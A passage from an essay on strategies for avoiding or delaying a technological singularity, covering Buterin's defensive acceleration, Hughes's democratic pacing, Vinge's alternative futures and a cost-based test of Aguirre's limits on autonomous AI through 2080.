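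Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which forbids much less. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better air filters, faster vaccines and more secure software. Participants in the January 2026 debate proposed a similar "technological immune system", which according to Mindplex would include vaccines against biological threats and "lawyer bots" against threats from AI.

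Defence could make a singularity easier to survive and limit the damage when somebody breaks a rule, but defence alone doesn't avoid a singularity in any sense. Buterin has also suggested building AI chips so that governments could cut the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency. But he hopes that people will eventually merge with AI to avoid being left behind, and anyone who succeeded would have a greater-than-human mind.

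A defensive strategy also has to keep succeeding. Nielsen (2024) regards supplying enough safety for each new power as a recurring problem, which arises for genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces as well as for superintelligence. A good defence against engineered viruses gives little reason to expect one against a hostile superintelligence.

Some supporters of limits on AI regard them as temporary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready, because it thinks people can slow its development but can't prevent it.

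### Letting voters set the pace

The sociologist James Hughes calls his position technoprogressive. *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes, 2009) defends individuals' right to control their own bodies, brains and reproduction, under democratic states that work for the public good. In an interview (Roux and Hughes), he adds that catastrophic threats from some new technologies require strong transnational regulation. He also favours redistribution. *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, from IEET, the institute he helped to found, calls for breaking up monopolies, taxing the rich more and providing income, education and healthcare to everyone. According to a critical review in The New Atlantis, Hughes would also like governments to issue vouchers for healthcare and enhancement.

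Under this design, voters could choose to avoid an intelligence explosion or to have one. People would give up the freedom to go ahead alone when their choice threatens others, which may conflict with the right to control one's own brain. That right supports a woman who wants an implant that would make her far more intelligent than everybody else, but the public good may count against her if her intelligence would endanger others. Hughes's two principles don't set the level of intelligence at which one should give way to the other, so voters or courts would have to set it, as they do speed limits.

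Hughes thinks the arrangement would last because self-government and technology that enables people would reinforce each other. A comment thread in The New Atlantis quotes him calling this a "virtuous circle." More capable citizens would govern better, and would then manage the next round of enhancement better. But if the first people to enhance themselves became richer and more influential, they could use that influence to keep the next enhancement for themselves. Vouchers and progressive taxes would make this harder if governments introduced them early enough.

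His definition of a citizen causes a further difficulty, because he expects it to widen from adult humans to "competent persons", including enhanced animals and sentient machines. If a sentient machine can both vote and copy itself, whoever owns the most computers can create the most voters. A thousand machine citizens that doubled every month would outnumber an electorate of 40 million within 16 months. Voters would have to limit copying or give all the copies one shared vote before the machines had a majority.

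Another critic, in The New Atlantis, welcomes Hughes's attempt to find a middle way between believing that technology will inevitably save people and believing that it will inevitably doom them. But the critic complains that Hughes never explains why fatalism is so common among transhumanists, and so gives no reason to think that his alternative would endure. Hughes doesn't need to convert every fatalist, because a democracy only needs a majority that keeps enforcing its rules. The larger problem is that voters in one country can't set the pace in another, and the transnational regulation he calls for does not yet exist for AI.

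### Vinge's futures in which it fails to happen

In his 2007 talk, Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe. But he thought a good planner should consider alternatives, so he described futures in which it doesn't happen even though nobody prevents it. They all begin with what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, in which the singularity still hasn't arrived by 2040 and the nerds who expected it are old.

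| Scenario | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The Age of Failed Dreams | Huge software projects fail, demand for better chips falls, and hardware stops improving even though physics would allow more | Nobody ever learns to write the software that would make full use of powerful hardware |
| A Return to MADness | Nuclear rivalry revives, and a war destroys civilisation in one "bad afternoon" | The old logic of mutually assured destruction (MAD) returns, and environmental stress makes it worse |
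| The Golden Age | Population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for many thousands of years | People with hope, information and good communication quickly learn to behave more wisely than their elites |
| The Wheel of Time | Civilisation falls or staggers, recovers, and falls again | Nature and technology are both dangerous enough that even the best planning eventually fails |

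Vinge also assumed in all of these scenarios that nobody invents faster-than-light travel. He feared that the Wheel of Time scenario was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

He took the underlying failure seriously. In September 1998, he ranked the possibilities on the Extropians email list and put a failure to get beyond ordinary software engineering second, behind only a very fast takeoff. That failure looks much less likely now. One symptom he gave was that software would remain the work of software engineers, but AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Progress towards superintelligence could still stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

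The Age of Failed Dreams avoids all three main kinds of singularity. Nobody chooses to give anything up, but AI progress largely ends, as in the similar future Vinge described in 1993. This future is stable only while the problem remains unsolved, because nobody is holding the research back and a single good idea could restart progress at any time.

Vinge's Golden Age scenario comes closest to what people who want enhancement without a singularity have in mind. It would give them time for what he called gentle experiments with population size and longer life. But he thought that even in this scenario the species would eventually become something greater, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years, which by his own definition would be a very late singularity.

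### Tool AI from 2030 to 2080

Aguirre's design has the clearest rules of those above, so it is the easiest to test. Suppose that in 2030 every major government adopts his limits on AI but leaves people free to enhance themselves, and that building a general, autonomous, superhuman system would then cost $10 billion. Chips and algorithms keep improving because the permitted tools need them. Each year, the same money buys 30% more computing, and better algorithms get 30% more out of it. By one estimate, the efficiency of algorithms now roughly triples every year, so this would be a large slowdown.

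| Year | Cost of the forbidden system if chips and algorithms each improve by 30% a year | The same if each improves by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2040 | $53 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2050 | $280,000 | $220 million |
| 2060 | $1,500 | $33 million |
| 2070 | $8 | $4.9 million |
| 2080 | 4 cents | $730,000 |

From 2030 to 2035, the limits work well because only the largest companies and states could afford to break them, and inspectors can visit every data centre big enough to matter. Hospitals find that a program for reading scans saves more lives if it can order further tests without waiting for a doctor. Regulators allow this, then make similar exceptions for power grids and warehouses. Each exception is sensible and covers one narrow task, but people gradually get used to AI that acts alone.

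Around 2040, thousands of companies could afford the forbidden system. Better algorithms have also cut the computing it needs to about one-fourteenth of the 2030 level, so governments have to lower their cap by the same factor to get the same protection. Some hospital tools now exceed the cap. Their owners ask for exemptions, and inspectors have to check that the exempted computers run nothing else.

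Around 2045, surgeons begin to offer implants that connect a narrow AI tool to the brain. The chip might be superhuman at mathematics, while the person supplies the general understanding and the goals. Neither the chip nor the person breaks Aguirre's rule, but together they are autonomous, general and more intelligent than any unaided human. If governments allow the implants, Vinge's singularity may arrive through enhancement while the limits on AI still hold. Forbidding the implants would restrict enhancement as well as AI, which the original design does not do.

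**Around 2050**, the forbidden system costs less than many houses. Inspecting large data centres no longer achieves much, because a small group could build the system on rented or second-hand machines. I think the design fails at this point, twenty years in and well before the end of the test.

Between 2050 and 2080, governments could monitor every powerful computer, but by 2060 that would include machines priced like laptops. They could hope that narrow defensive tools would contain any illegal superintelligence, though nobody knows whether such tools could. Or they could have slowed progress in chips and algorithms from the start. If each improved by only 10% a year, the forbidden system would still cost $730,000 in 2080, so the limits might last nearly fifty years. But this would mean giving up a great deal of AI progress.

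The limits would break later if chips stopped getting cheaper for physical reasons. If only algorithms improved, by 30% a year, the cost would not fall to $280,000 until 2070. If superhuman AI needed an insight that nobody found, the limits could hold much longer, though the lack of that insight, rather than the limits, would then be protecting people.

### Whether limits betray transhumanism

Many transhumanists would dislike these limits even if they worked. In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More included "perpetual progress" in his basic outlook and cited Nietzsche's idea that humanity is a bridge to something higher. A permanent cap on intelligence would make humanity the endpoint instead. Someone born in 2050 might live for a thousand years and never be allowed to understand more than a gifted person of 2030 could.

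In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) says he wants humans to become superintelligent, compassionate and creative, but he doesn't advocate the singularity, which he regards as neither good nor evil in itself. He suggests that experiencing one may be "a failure mode", because it would mean that people had failed to stay in control. On this view, a limit that keeps people in control serves the transhumanist aim.

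Hughes could add that voters can raise any limit they have set, and Vinge expected humanity to outgrow its present form even in his Golden Age. But these replies work only for temporary limits, which may only postpone a singularity. A permanent limit does mean giving up open-ended growth.

Delay also leads to more deaths if it holds back cures. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. A design that encourages research on ageing can partly answer this objection, but Max More would say the answer is incomplete if only AGI could find the cure in time.

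### Whether it would be safer to stay as we are

Critics of enhancement can instead argue that if every improvement creates pressure for the next, it might be safer to accept ageing, ordinary minds and roughly the technology that people already have. Some of the evidence for this comes from transhumanists. IEET's *Rational Capitulationism* observes that existential risks, or dangers that could destroy humanity, have multiplied rapidly since 1945, and that the probability of such a disaster is also growing. The critics' case is strongest for engineered diseases and superintelligent AI, because neither can threaten anyone until somebody develops it.

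Vinge replied in effect that the present condition isn't safe either. He said that governments might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days between 1970 and 1990, and that a return to that situation was very plausible. In a note from 2008, he added that anyone who would bet human survival on the "kindly disposition of Mother Earth" was ignoring the discoveries of twentieth-century science. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. These would require more technology, because launches would have to be at least ten times cheaper than they were in 2007. He admitted that cheap access to space is very close to a weapon of mass destruction, but thought the long-term gain in safety was worth the risk.

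More replies that ageing already kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, so accepting the present condition means accepting those deaths. Hughes is more conciliatory. He thinks democratic states can address the critics' concerns about safety and fair access without giving up enhancement.

Accepting the present condition would also need enforcement. Somebody would have to stop the company whose dementia drug improves memory in healthy people, and the programmer whose better algorithm makes a forbidden system cheaper. If the whole world agreed to stop, the critics could answer that fewer people would be working on such things, so fewer would be able to break the rules. But if only some countries agreed, the research would continue in the others.
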